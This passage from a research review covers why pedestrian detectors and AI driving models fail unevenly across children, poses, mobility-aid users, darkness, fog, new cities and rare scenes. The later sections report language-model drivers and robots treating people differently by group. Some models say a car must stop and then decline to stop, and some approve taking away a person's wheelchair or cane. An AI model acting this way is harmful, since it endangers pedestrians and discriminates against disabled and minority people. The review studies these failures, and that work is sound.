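The new experiments by Khoshkdahan and colleagues concern how people stand and which parts of them are visible. Their images come from 31 European cities and contain 194,909 pedestrians more than 60 pixels tall, nearly ten times as many people as Li and colleagues labelled by age. They could audit this many people because the dataset already marked 17 points on each body, including the knees, ankles and elbows, and recorded which way each person was facing, so software could classify poses by measuring angles. For example, it grouped people whose knees were nearly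 straight and whose legs were close together, which roughly corresponds to standing still.

At a confidence threshold of 0.25, eight detectors had an average miss rate of 22.47%. The miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people with their legs together than for people with their legs apart or bent, and 4.9 points higher for people with straight elbows than for people with at least one sharply bent elbow. People seen from the side had a miss rate 3.0 points higher than people facing the car and 6.3 points higher than people facing away. The side view matters most for safety because it is how a driver usually sees someone crossing the road.

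Hidden limbs made a bigger difference. When a hip, knee or ankle was out of sight, the miss rate was on average 21.1 percentage points higher than when it was visible. The difference was 12.2 points for joints in the arms and shoulders, and 4.7 points for the eyes, ears and nose. A parked car can easily hide someone's legs and leave the head and shoulders in view, and it may hide a small child almost completely.

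To check whether the gaps between poses arose because some people appeared small in the image, Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated the analysis on people more than 110 pixels tall, about half of the total. Every gap stayed in the same direction, and the average gaps changed by less than 1.5 points. Pose therefore affects detection separately from size, at least in this range of sizes.

The people detectors find hardest to detect are not the rarest in the images. Straight elbows are three times as common as bent ones, yet detectors do worse on them. People facing away are the least common of the three orientations and the easiest to detect. These counts come from the test images. The detectors were trained on other datasets, but the proportions are unlikely to be reversed there. A plausible reason for the pattern is that a person with arms and legs spread has a more distinctive outline than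 a person standing straight, who could be mistaken for a post. If so, adding more pictures of people standing still might help less than their share of the data suggests.

The size of a gap can also depend on the detector's threshold. In this audit, the gap between the two leg positions for F2DNet, a pedestrian-specific model, grew from 2.9 points at a threshold of 0.25 to 10.8 points at 0.75, because the higher threshold removed many more of the boxes around people with their legs together. The model, images and labels were the same at both thresholds. If an audit reports a gap at only one threshold, a developer who uses another could get a noticeably different result.

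Extra training can also narrow one gap while widening another. The team further trained YOLOv12-S, a small general-purpose detector, on CityPersons. At a threshold of 0.75, the gap between leg positions fell from 12.6 points to 6.8. The gap between side and back views rose from 7.7 to 11.5, which a developer who checked only leg positions would have missed.

### Wheelchairs, walkers and canes

Public driving datasets contain too few wheelchair users for a comparison like the one for children. For *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) therefore staged scenes in a car park at Polytechnique Montréal. Graduate students used three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes in front of a camera on a four-metre pole. The researchers labelled more than 28,000 images with nine categories of pedestrian, then trained seven detectors on part of the data and tested them on the rest.

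The table gives the average precision at 50% overlap for the three detectors with the best overall results.

| Category | YOLOX | Faster R-CNN | Deformable DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian without an aid | 66.2 | 61.3 | 62.3 |
| Person with a cane | 16.2 | 16.6 | 26.0 |
| Person walking with a walker | 46.9 | 71.6 | 33.1 |
| Person resting with a walker | 79.5 | 77.7 | 73.1 |
| Person in a self-propelled wheelchair | 88.9 | 86.4 | 87.7 |
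| Person pushing an empty wheelchair | 39.5 | 61.3 | 55.8 |
| Person pushing someone in a wheelchair | 98.3 | 97.1 | 94.8 |

A detector can score low here even when it finds the person, because a box counts as correct only if it also has the right category. Liu and colleagues found that detectors often confused cane users with pedestrians who had no aid. A car that labels a cane user as an ordinary pedestrian can still brake, but the error becomes a problem if the car predicts that the person will cross at an ordinary walking speed and they take twice as long.

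The high scores for wheelchair users suggest that they are not inherently hard for a camera to detect. After training on thousands of images of wheelchairs, the detectors found wheelchair users more reliably than people on foot. If an ordinary detector does badly on wheelchair users, the cause is more likely to be too few training examples than a limit of the camera. A developer can address that by collecting more examples.

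The test was easy, though. The same few wheelchairs appeared in training and testing, on the same day and in the same car park, and none of the students normally used a mobility aid. The high pole also gave a clearer view than a car's camera would have, with less chance of a parked vehicle blocking it. The tracking results show how far performance could fall in less familiar footage. In one test video, every combination of detector and tracker scored below 10% for cane users. In the other, the best scored above 60%, but the detectors had trained on other frames from the same recording.

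### How much of the child gap is body size

Part of the gap may exist because children appear smaller than adults at the same distance. Li and colleagues did not compare children with adults who appeared the same size in the image, so their results cannot show how much of the gap is due to size.

Size in the image alone could in principle produce a gap between adults and children as large as the published one. Suppose a detector misses 50% of small figures and 10% of large ones, whatever the person's age. If 30% of the adults and 80% of the children are small in the images, the detector will miss 22% of the adults and 42% of the children, close to the published averages of 23.75% and 43.89%. But a detector that also had trouble recognising children at any image size could produce the same averages if the mix of small and large figures were different.

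Brandão tried to limit the effect by using only people who were near the camera and mostly unobstructed, but detectors still did worse on children. This restriction removes the smallest figures but does not make the remaining children as tall in the image as the adults. Brandão also suggested that children are harder to detect because they run, play and bend down more. The pose audit casts some doubt on running as a cause, since detectors did better on people with moving legs and bent arms. But the audit did not separate children from adults or measure people who were crouching.

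Separating the causes would be fairly simple with the existing labels. Researchers could sort people into bands by pixel height and compare children with adults in each band, much as Khoshkdahan and colleagues did with a single cut at 110 pixels. With 591 children, the bands would have to be quite wide. Any remaining gap would point to something other than size, such as posture, proportions or too few children in the training data. So far, the evidence supports only the conclusion that size probably explains a large part of the gap.

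Whether size explains why cameras detect children less reliably matters more for choosing a remedy than for judging the danger. A child on a crossing 40 metres away appears smaller in the camera image than an adult in the same place, and the car has to stop for both. A comparison at equal pixel height would match that child with an adult perhaps 60 metres away, for whom the car has more time to brake. Estimating the risk requires comparing children and adults at the same real distance, which the published audits did not do.

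### From public detectors to vehicles on the road

None of these audits tested a production vehicle. Commercial developers train on private data, choose their own thresholds and usually combine many frames before the car acts. Brandão pointed out in 2019 that vehicles often carry lidar and capture the same pedestrian repeatedly as they approach, so the gap in collisions would probably differ from the gap in detection on still images. Repeated frames help most as the car gets closer and the pedestrian appears larger.

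Whether a better camera would close the detection gap between children and adults depends on how much of the gap is due to children's smaller size. Suppose a child 48 metres away is 50 pixels tall in the image. A camera with twice the resolution in each direction would show the same child at that height from 96 metres away. If size is the only cause, the gap would then appear only well beyond the distance a car needs to stop at city speeds. If the detector has also learned too little about what children look like, some of the gap would remain at 48 metres.

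Lidar should reduce gaps that depend on light, because it supplies its own. It would not remove the gap between children and adults, since fewer laser pulses hit a child than an adult at the same distance. Brandão noted that lidar training data can also be skewed. The audits therefore apply more closely to vehicles that rely on cameras alone than to vehicles with several kinds of sensor. Even for camera-only vehicles, they are better evidence about which groups to test than about how often the car would fail. Some researchers propose using vision-language models as drivers, but these models have had much less testing of this kind.

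Better detectors tend to have smaller gaps. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that Cascade R-CNN had both the lowest overall miss rate, 5.63% at a threshold of 0.25, and the smallest gaps for pose and hidden joints. It is reasonable to expect a commercial system with far more training data to do better still. But lower miss rates can come with a larger relative difference between groups. In the preprint by Li and colleagues, CSP missed 37.74% of adults and 50.42% of children, so it was 1.3 times as likely to miss a child as an adult. Faster R-CNN missed only 6.92% of adults and 28.26% of children, but it was four times as likely to miss a child. A developer could therefore reduce misses in both groups while children's share of the remaining misses grows.

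## Darkness, bad weather, unfamiliar places and rare situations

How often a detector misses people also depends on the light, the weather and the street. Darkness and fog can remove information before the sensor data reach the model, and more training data cannot restore it. In an unfamiliar city, the sensor data contain the information but the model may not have learned to interpret it, which more training data can address.

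### Darkness and glare

A camera pixel counts photons, or particles of light, and the count varies at random by about its square root. By day a pixel might collect 10,000 photons with a random error of 100, or 1%, so a coat 5% darker than the road behind it stands out. On a dark street it might collect 100 photons with an error of 10, or 10%, which is enough to hide the coat. A detector can reduce this noise by pooling neighbouring pixels, but this works less well for small figures. The child in the earlier example covers four-ninths as many pixels as an adult, so about 50% more noise remains after pooling. In principle, darkness should therefore widen the gap between children and adults. Glare, by contrast, fills the pixels to their limit, so everything in that part of the image comes out white.

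Many night images contain enough signal to detect a person but look different from the daytime images that fill datasets such as KITTI. Adding more night images to the training data should help in these cases. When the signal is missing, only a better sensor or a second one can help. DeGeurin (2026), in *How can self-driving cars see better?*, describes a light sensor from Penn State that adjusts between bright and dark scenes faster than existing devices.

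Evidence from cars on sale comes mostly from automatic emergency braking, a driver-assistance system that applies the brakes if the driver doesn't react to an imminent collision. Cars with this system usually have simpler sensors than a robotaxi. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, compared crash rates for cars with and without automatic braking for pedestrians. According to IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022), cars with the system had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes overall, but no fewer at night on roads without streetlights.

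Newer cars are better at avoiding pedestrians at night. For *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), the American Automobile Association (AAA) drove four cars at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy crossing the road. The cars avoided the dummy in 12 of 20 night runs, whereas earlier versions of the same models had hit it at full speed in all 16 night runs in 2019. AAA notes that manufacturers had changed both hardware and software in the meantime, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from better training data.

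Darkness also delayed detection. By day the Honda Accord warned its driver 17 to 18 metres from the dummy. At night it failed to react in two of five runs, and in the other three it warned only 7 to 11 metres away. A car braking as hard as its tyres allow needs a little over six metres to stop from 40 km/h. In one run the Accord began braking at 5.9 metres and hit the dummy at 17.5 km/h, although an audit of still images might have counted the dummy as detected.

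### Reflective clothing on the test track

In January 2025 IIHS published night tests of three cars with a dummy in four outfits: black clothes, white clothes, a reflective jacket, and clothes with the reflective strips that road workers wear. The cars approached at 25 mph (40 km/h) with no street lighting and at two levels of illumination. Zino reports in *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems* that the Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%. Neither car slowed when the dummy wore the reflective strips. The Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in every run but one.

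The effect of reflective clothing differed between the cars. The Honda hit the dummy in the reflective jacket every time (Streetsblog USA, 2025). The Mazda did better with the jacket than with white clothes, and better with white than with black (Claims Journal, *IIHS*, 2025). But it slowed less for the dummy in white when the street was brighter.

AAA tested high-visibility clothing later that year, both by day and at night. The table shows how many of five runs ended without a collision.

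| Car | Day, ordinary clothing | Day, high-visibility | Night, ordinary clothing | Night, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Toyota Camry | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The Honda may have failed because its training data contained too few people in reflective clothing at night, when headlights turn the strips into bright bars with a dark shape between them, quite unlike their appearance by day. The strips could also have overloaded the camera, or the software might have discarded bright reflective shapes because they resemble signs and traffic cones. An observer at the track couldn't tell these causes apart. The Camry and the Tesla avoided the dummy in high-visibility clothing in every night run, so current sensors can generally cope with it, though the Honda's camera may not. Only the manufacturer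 is likely to have everything needed to find the cause: the recorded images, the detector's output on them and, ideally, a version of the detector retrained with more images of reflective clothing at night.

Another limit of these track tests is that a collision is not necessarily a detection failure. The tests measure whether the whole car stops, which is what matters to the pedestrian. In daylight, with the dummy in ordinary clothing, the Tesla gave a warning in all five runs, at least 23 metres away, so it had detected something. But it never applied its emergency brakes, and slowed only because the driver lifted off the accelerator. It hit the dummy twice, at about 26 km/h.

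### Rain, fog and snow

Fog droplets scatter light, which weakens the contrast between a person and the background. The loss grows exponentially with distance:

remaining contrast = e^(−3d / V)

Here d is the distance to the person and V is the visibility, the distance at which about 5% of the contrast remains. With a visibility of 100 metres, a person 20 metres away keeps 55% of their contrast and a person 50 metres away keeps 22%. Fog affects lidar more because its light has to travel out and back. If the fog weakens laser light as much as visible light, only 5% of the pulse gets through the fog on the round trip to an object 50 metres away, and the usual losses weaken it further.

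Raindrops on a lens blur patches of the image, falling snowflakes reflect laser pulses and produce points where there is nothing solid, and snow on the road covers lane markings. A model can learn to ignore snowflakes and work around blurred patches if its training data contain enough examples, but training cannot recover information from light that never returned to the sensor.

Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024), in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, tested how fog affects the detection of pedestrians from different groups. They used DETR, a detector trained on MS COCO, in the driving simulator CARLA. In each experiment, every pedestrian in the simulated town was a copy of the same figure, and the fog was set to one of five intensities. A simulated car took about 1,000 images as it drove around. With this setup, the team could change the person or the fog while keeping nearly everything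 else the same.

The detector did worse on everyone as the fog thickened. Gender and skin tone made little difference, but the detector was worse at detecting child-sized figures. The largest difference in recall (the share of people found) between body sizes was 9.45 points in clear air, 3.24 points at 75% fog and 4.95 points in the thickest fog.

The gap probably narrowed because the detector was missing the larger figures too, so the change is not reassuring. The experiment also used only three figures for each body-size group, so one figure's clothes or shape could have influenced the result.

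### New cities and countries

Ordinary objects look different in a new country. In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained a lidar detector on the German dataset KITTI and tested it on Waymo's public data from Phoenix, San Francisco and Mountain View. The detector had to draw a three-dimensional box around each car, and the box had to overlap the correct one by more than 70%. The table gives average precision for unobstructed cars within 30 metres, with the boxes compared first in three dimensions and then as outlines seen from above.

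| Training data | Three dimensions | From above |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 11.9% | 45.2% |
| KITTI, with its cars resized to match Waymo's average | 53.3% | 84.6% |
| KITTI, plus ten labelled Waymo scenes | 70.9% | 87.4% |
| Waymo | 85.3% | 90.1% |

The detector had mostly found the American cars, but drew boxes the size of German cars around them. For example, a pickup truck might be 5 metres long, 2 metres wide and 1.8 metres high, and the detector might give it a box of 4 by 1.8 by 1.5 metres. Even if the box lies entirely inside the truck, the overlap is only 60%, and the truck counts as missed. When Wang and colleagues gave each detected car its true size without changing its position, precision rose from 11.9% to 77.1%. The failure is therefore much milder than the original score suggests, and easy to correct, but a wrong size can still cause trouble, since a planner that underestimates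 a truck's length by a metre may leave too little room.

The study covered only cars, so it doesn't show how well pedestrian detection transfers. The datasets also came from different lidars, and Waymo's returned about ten times as many points per car as the one used for nuScenes. *AutoExpert* (2025) reports that a lidar detector trained on one dataset did much worse on another, and attributes this to different lidars. A drop in performance between two datasets is therefore weak evidence about geography unless someone has checked the sensors too. In the German–American test, correcting car size alone recovered most of the loss, so size is the better explanation there.

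Planners depend on place in a less obvious way. NAVSIM, a standard benchmark of recorded driving, has separate training and test scenes. But in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found that 89.6% of the test scenes lie within four metres of a training scene. They re-split the data so that each area belonged to only one set. Then they compared models trained on the old and new splits, using 7,941 scenes that neither version had seen.

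Three planners that use cameras or lidar scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower, out of 100, when trained on the new division. A planner without any sensors, which cannot recognise a place, lost only 1.5 points. DiffusionDrive, one of the three, lost 6.9 points where the old training data included a drive through the same spot in the same direction, and 0.7 points elsewhere. Two of the models trained on the old division had memorised the streets and drew roads that no camera could see almost as accurately as visible ones.

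*Driving on Memory* had reached a different conclusion, because removing Pittsburgh from one model's training data did not lower its score on a test that included artificially re-rendered scenes. Poh and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from the training data of two other models and tested them on the original recordings. Both models lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in other cities.

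Memorised streets also make tests between countries harder to interpret. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026), the planner SparseDrive was trained only on data from Boston. Its planned path differed from the human driver's by an average of 0.61 metres in Boston and 1.06 to 1.32 metres in three districts of Singapore, where people drive on the left. Part of that increase may be due to unfamiliar streets rather than a new country, because Poh and colleagues found that SparseDrive's error also rose, from 0.61 to 0.76 metres, when they tested it on unfamiliar streets in the cities where it had trained. The collision rate was higher on those streets (0.79%) than in Singapore (0.10% to 0.51%), but rates this low can change a lot with a few scenes.

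Further training on local data recovers part of the lost performance. *RoCA* (2025) trained a small version of SparseDrive on recordings from the target city. In scenes where the car had to turn, this cut the path error by 26% when the system moved from Boston to Singapore and by 34% in the other direction. Recorded human driving may not be necessary for adaptation. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapted planners from Singapore to Boston and Pittsburgh without it, and the adapted planners did much better than those transferred unchanged.

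### Rare objects and behaviour

Rare situations can cause a planner to fail even on a clear day in a familiar street. For *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) built 100 pairs of short routes in the CARLA simulator. The routes in each pair have the same road and traffic, but one includes something unfamiliar, such as an animal crossing or a road blocked by hay bales. Across seven driving models, the success rate was on average 22.8% lower on the unfamiliar routes. The success rate of TransFuser++, which uses cameras and lidar, fell from 78.5% to 61.1%. A rule-based driver with full knowledge of the simulation succeeded on 95.3% of the unfamiliar routes, so nearly all of them could be completed.

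The drop in performance depended on what the car had to do. For the four best models, a combined measure of driving quality and success fell by 7.2% when they had to slow or stop for something with an unfamiliar appearance. It fell by 33.6% when they had to steer around it, and by 53.6% when they needed behaviour that was rare in their training, such as waiting at a completely blocked road. In one scenario, a group of pedestrians walked along the car's lane. SimLingo, a model that describes the scene in words as it drives, collided in 87% of these runs, and its descriptions often mentioned a car or cyclist that wasn't there.

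Better perception would not fix all of this. PlanT 2.0 receives the exact position of every object from the simulator, yet its score fell from 100 to zero when the researchers removed the traffic cones from a construction site and left the large warning sign. It had learned to change lanes for cones, much as the planners described earlier had learned to keep going straight. Detection may involve a similar shortcut. In the animal scenes, HiP-AD, a camera-based model, was more likely to label an animal a pedestrian if its legs were clearly visible and looked human, and it placed the box around the legs. It often missed or mislabeled low, compact animals such as pigs. This is consistent with the idea that detectors rely on legs and could therefore miss wheelchair users, though simulated animals are only indirect evidence.

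Tests on real recordings avoid the artificial look of a simulator but lack matched pairs. In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 unusual scenes, including accidents, road closures, night driving and bad weather, and tested recent models on them without further training. Most models scored between 3 and 5 on the team's scale, which corresponds to errors such as driving at the wrong speed or ignoring an instruction. Alpamayo 2, a driving model that writes out its reasoning before acting, scored highest at 5.06, and the older planner UniAD scored 3.29. Two general-purpose models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.6 Flash, scored 4.05 and 4.18.

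Wagner and colleagues conclude that reasoning models handle rare scenes better. But AutoVLA, which also reasons in words, scored only 3.13. Newer or larger training sets may also explain the better models' lead. The collection contains no matching ordinary scenes, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the difficulty comes from rarity.

More examples should help with rare objects and behaviour, because the sensors usually record them well, but it is hard to find enough. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) released *WOD-E2E*, about 12 hours of Waymo recordings of situations that occur less than 0.03% of the time. If that percentage refers to driving time, 12 hours of such situations correspond to at least 40,000 hours of driving, and those 12 hours have to cover every kind of rare event.

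### Separating people from conditions

A group can have a high miss rate because cameras tend to record its members in difficult scenes, or because a particular condition makes them harder to detect than other people. The overall miss rate mixes the two:

miss rate of group g = Σ (share of group g in condition c) × (miss rate of group g in condition c)

Suppose two audits compare road workers with other pedestrians and reach the same overall result.

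| | Share recorded at night | Missed by day | Missed at night | Missed overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit A, other pedestrians | 20% | 10% | 40% | 16% |
| Audit A, road workers | 60% | 10% | 40% | 28% |
| Audit B, other pedestrians | 30% | 10% | 30% | 16% |
| Audit B, road workers | 30% | 10% | 70% | 28% |

In audit A, the detector works equally well on both groups in the same light, and its results are worse for road workers only because more of them appear at night. Improving night detection for everyone would help road workers most. In audit B, the detector has a specific problem with road workers in the dark, perhaps because of their reflective strips.

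A stratified comparison, which compares the groups within each condition, tells these cases apart. To get a single figure, an auditor can then recalculate both groups' miss rates using the same mix of conditions. If 30% of each group were recorded at night, the 12-point gap would disappear in audit A and stay at 12 points in audit B. The gap in audit A still matters if road workers really spend more of their time on dark roads, because they then face more misses than other people, whatever the cause. It is misleading only if the dataset exaggerates how often they work at night.

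Pathiraja and colleagues ran into this problem with skin tone. Besides the simulation, they tested DETR on artificially darkened photographs from FACET, a dataset for testing fairness. At every level of darkness, it detected the lightest-skinned people best and the darkest-skinned people worst. When they kept only images in which everyone had the same skin-tone label, the detector did better on darker-skinned people by every measure except its confidence in correct detections. They suggest that having people of different groups in one image affects how the detector distributes its boxes. The filter may also have changed the scenes, for example by removing crowded ones. Either way, the original difference cannot be attributed to skin tone alone.

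The same study found no sign that poor light made the difference worse. The detector did better on lighter-skinned people in photographs that annotators marked as well lit, but about equally well on both groups in dimly lit ones. Artificially darkening an image is a poor substitute for this comparison, because multiplying every pixel by the same number doesn't add the noise of a real night image or the glare of headlights.

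In the simulation, the difference between child-sized and larger figures disappeared when they were close to the car. But the team seems to have judged distance by the area of the bounding box, so it was probably comparing figures of equal size in the image, which provides little evidence about the risk at equal distance.

AAA's track tests varied light and clothing separately, so they are a small stratified comparison with real cars. For the Accord, clothing made no difference by day. At night, the car reacted in three of five runs with ordinary clothing and none of five with high-visibility clothing. This matches the pattern of audit B, but five runs are very few. If clothing had no effect and the three night reactions were spread by chance over the ten runs, all three would fall among the ordinary-clothing runs one time in twelve. The CR-V's failures in the IIHS tests make chance a less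 likely explanation, though the CR-V is a different model.

Audits of images run short of data just as quickly. If an auditor divided the 591 children that Li and colleagues labelled by two levels of light, two kinds of weather and three distances, the 12 cells would average 49 children each. With a miss rate of 40%, the margin of error in a cell of that size is about 14 percentage points either way. The rainy cells would be much smaller. A simulator can fill every cell, as long as its fog, pedestrians and darkness are realistic enough that the detector fails in the same way as it does on real images.

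## Biased decisions by language-model drivers and robots

A vehicle can detect a pedestrian correctly and still be less likely to stop for them than for someone else. Many driving models learn from recordings of human drivers, and some newer ones also learn from text on the web. Both sources contain patterns in how people treat one another, and a model can learn these patterns.

### Whom human drivers stop for

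Kahn, McMahon and colleagues (2017), in *Racial Bias in Drivers' Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, tested drivers at an intersection in Portland, Oregon, before and after the city marked a crosswalk there. They hired young Black and White men and women, dressed them in grey T-shirts and jeans, and had them wait at the kerb while observers recorded what drivers did. Before the marking, the first car to arrive stopped in only 9 of 319 attempts. Afterwards, the first car stopped in 59% of attempts by White pedestrians and 49% by Black pedestrians, and in 61% of attempts by women and 51% by men. Drivers also came closer to Black pedestrians. They stopped behind the stop line for 52% of the White men's crossings but only 29% of the Black men's.

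The experiment used only ten pedestrians at the marked crosswalk, including one Black woman, so some of the difference could come from differences between individuals. The groups also waited about the same time, eight or nine seconds on average. In an earlier Portland experiment by some of the same researchers, Black men waited 32% longer than White men.

A Las Vegas study with one Black and one White woman had mixed results. At a crosswalk in a high-income area, drivers yielded slightly more often to the Black woman waiting at the kerb than to the White woman (55% against 47%), according to Insurance Journal's *Black Pedestrians at Higher Risk Than Whites at Crosswalks* (2017). But Denning reports in *The Role of Race—and Brain Science—in Pedestrian Fatalities* that once the Black woman was in the road, significantly more cars drove through the crosswalk in the high-income area than through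 one in a low-income area. There was no such difference for the White woman.

Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin filmed more than 20,000 crossings at two intersections. Their paper, *Unyielding Bias* (2025), reports that drivers yielded less often to men, people with darker skin and people who looked homeless. Differences in who crossed against the signal did not explain the results for skin tone or homelessness. Chandra Bhat, who led the project, predicts that a driverless car trained on this footage would behave the same way, but the team has not tested this.

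Whether Bhat is right depends on what information the car's planner receives and how it chooses actions. A planner that receives only boxes labelled "pedestrian" can't tell Black people from White people, but a network that works directly from pixels could learn the difference. Suppose such a network learned the Portland rates exactly, in otherwise identical scenes. If it chose its actions at random at those rates, it would reproduce the ten-point gap. If it always took the more common action, it would stop for every White pedestrian and no Black pedestrian, because human drivers stopped for more than half of the White pedestrians (59%) but less than half of the Black pedestrians (49%). Few real scenes are this evenly balanced, but a network that copies human drivers can increase their bias as well as reproduce it.

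More driving data of the same kind would not help, because a planner that learns by imitation uses the driver's action as the label. A driver who fails to stop adds a bad label, and these bad labels are more common for one group. Training in simulation, with rewards for good driving, should weaken the effect, as should a separate check of each plan against traffic law, like the one in Waymo's cars.

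### FairYield's text scenarios

Some researchers propose letting general-purpose language models make driving decisions, because the models' broad knowledge could help in situations nobody programmed for. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces FairYield, a benchmark that tests whether such models stop more readily for some people than for others.

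The researchers started with 23,812 street images from three public datasets, each with exactly one labelled pedestrian. For the text version, the All Else Being Equal test, they selected 3,346 images in which the pedestrian was close to the car and began to cross in the next frame. A vision-language model described each scene in up to five sentences. The researchers then deleted any mention of the pedestrian's gender and discarded descriptions that implied the driver had to stop, which left 3,157 scenarios. They inserted a description of the pedestrian that mentioned traits such as age, religion or disability, and recorded whether a language model would stop the car. The rest of the text stayed the same, so any change in the decision must come from the inserted words.

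Qwen-3, a small open model, reacted strongly to how the pedestrian was described. It stopped in 92% of scenarios when the text gave no gender and in 61% when the pedestrian was a woman. The rate for men was between the two, so the gap between women and men was smaller than 31 points, and part of the drop probably came from mentioning gender at all. Qwen-3 stopped only 10% of the time for pedestrians described as paralysed.

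It is contradictory to describe a person as both paralysed and about to walk across the road, and the model may have inferred that the person would not move. That would be faulty reasoning rather than valuing disabled people less, though the car would be just as unlikely to stop. But this doesn't explain why Qwen-3 also had some of its lowest stop rates for people described as nonspeaking or as having ADHD.

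Qwen-3 was not simply copying human drivers. Drivers in Portland stopped more readily for women, and Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which drivers were more likely to yield to disabled people.

The other three models, Llama-3.1, Mistral and GPT-4o, stopped almost every time for most groups. Llama-3.1 stopped for 95% of paralysed pedestrians and at least 99.6% of people in every other disability category. GPT-4o, which is much larger than the others, stopped significantly less often for Muslim, Christian and Sikh pedestrians than for Jewish ones. The differences were only about half a percentage point, or roughly 16 of the 3,157 scenarios, but with this many scenarios even tiny differences can be statistically significant.

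Yoldas and colleagues counted the model's more probable answer as its decision. If an inserted word lowers the probability of "yes" from 51% to 49%, the decision changes from stopping to driving on. Small shifts in a model's probabilities can therefore produce large differences in stop rates, although a car that acted on the more probable answer would be just as sensitive to those shifts.

### FairYield's images

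Changing only the pedestrian is much harder in a photograph than in a text, so the researchers used what they call a Self-Consistency test for images. They first asked a vision-language model whether the pedestrian meant to cross, and whether the car had to stop for them to cross safely. If it answered yes to both, they asked it separately whether the car should stop and which groups the pedestrian belonged to. Since the model had already answered that stopping was necessary, its decision should not vary with the group.

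| Model | Median stop rate across groups | Example of a difference between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-VL | 30% | Women 35%, men 28% |
| SPHINX | 15% | Black people 20%, White people 10% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL | 8% | Lightest skin 7%, darkest skin 0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 1% | Indian people 50%, most other ethnicities below 4% |

The low stop rates are more alarming than the differences between pedestrians, because they show that these models are unfit to drive no matter who is crossing. Immediately after responding that the pedestrian needed the car to stop, the models mostly responded that it should not.

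Qwen-2.5-VL's results for skin tone resemble the bias of human drivers in the United States, but SPHINX showed the opposite pattern, stopping more often for people it labelled as Black. The test relies on each model's own guess of the pedestrian's group, so it can only show how a model treats people it labels in a certain way. Someone standing in shadow may look darker and also be harder to see, and the test cannot separate these two effects. The test excludes GPT-4o because it refused to guess people's ethnicity, gender or other characteristics.

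Seven of the eight models in the two tests have only about 7 to 13 billion parameters. All eight are general-purpose models that the researchers used without further training for driving. Each decision was a single answer about a text or a still image. The results therefore provide little evidence about purpose-built driving models such as Alpamayo 2, and no direct evidence about any vehicle in service.

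The vision-language model used to generate the text scenarios included the pedestrian's gender 258 times without being prompted to. If a driving system turns images into text before it decides, personal details can enter the decision the same way. This could also be a problem with better models. Deleting the details first looks like a sensible safeguard, since on average the models stopped more often without them.

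Yoldas and colleagues did not investigate where the biases come from. Web text is a plausible source, but confirming it would require retraining a model on altered text and checking whether the differences changed.

### Robots that choose between people

Robots can acquire similar associations from models that connect images with words. OpenAI's CLIP learned to match pictures to captions from the web. In *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes*, Hundt, Agnew and colleagues (2022) tested a published method that uses CLIP to interpret commands for a robot arm. In a simulator, they placed two blocks with photographs of faces in front of the arm and told it, for example, to put the "doctor block" in a box. They used 62 such commands in 1.3 million trials.

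The robot arm put blocks with men's faces in the box in about 50% of trials and blocks with women's faces in about 40%. It chose blocks with Black men's faces about 10% more often when told to pack a "criminal block" than a "person block", and blocks with Latino men's faces about 10% more often for a "janitor block". A face doesn't show whether someone is a criminal or a doctor, so the researchers counted doing nothing as the right response, which the arm did in only a third of trials.

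CLIP is the likely source of these associations, because the rest of the arm's training consisted of moving objects on a table. But OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, and Hundt and colleagues did not compare the arm with a version that used a different model. Web pictures of Black men captioned as criminals would teach the association even if such pictures were plentiful, so the problem would not mainly be a shortage of data.

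*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) studied language models that choose a robot's actions. It gave GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B unfinished sentences about a robot's task and a person, then compared the probabilities of the possible endings. As a security robot rating people's risk as low, medium or high, Mistral gave "high" a probability of at least 70% for Palestinian, Muslim and Middle Eastern people. As a factory robot, GPT-3.5 placed low trust in blind, mute and paralysed people. But some results went the other way, with both models giving low rescue priority to White and able-bodied people.

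In the same study, a model predicted a dirty room when the occupant was called a "gypsy" but not when the occupant was called Romani, although in English both words refer to the same people. Many Romani people consider "gypsy" a slur, and the difference suggests that the model learned these associations from text, where writers use the two words in different contexts.

These experiments assume that the robot knows personal details about people and includes them in its prompt. They involved no physical robot, and both models are now several generations old. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025) reports that, in separate tests of harmful commands, the models overwhelmingly approved taking away someone's wheelchair, crutch or cane. Failing to refuse such a command would be dangerous even if the model treated every group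 alike.

Later, less direct evidence suggests that the problem persists. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) documents 506 cases in which software agents made different choices in everyday situations depending on the social group of their assigned persona. *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications* (2026) describes a simpler test in which a model planned a robot's route to a member of an office's HR staff. Across 100 runs, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1 consistently chose the same woman. The researchers suggest that her age, gender and cultural background may have made her seem more experienced, but her position on the map or in the list could also explain the choice. Azeem and colleagues guarded against order effects by presenting each pair of people in both orders.

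### Delivery robots and wheelchair users

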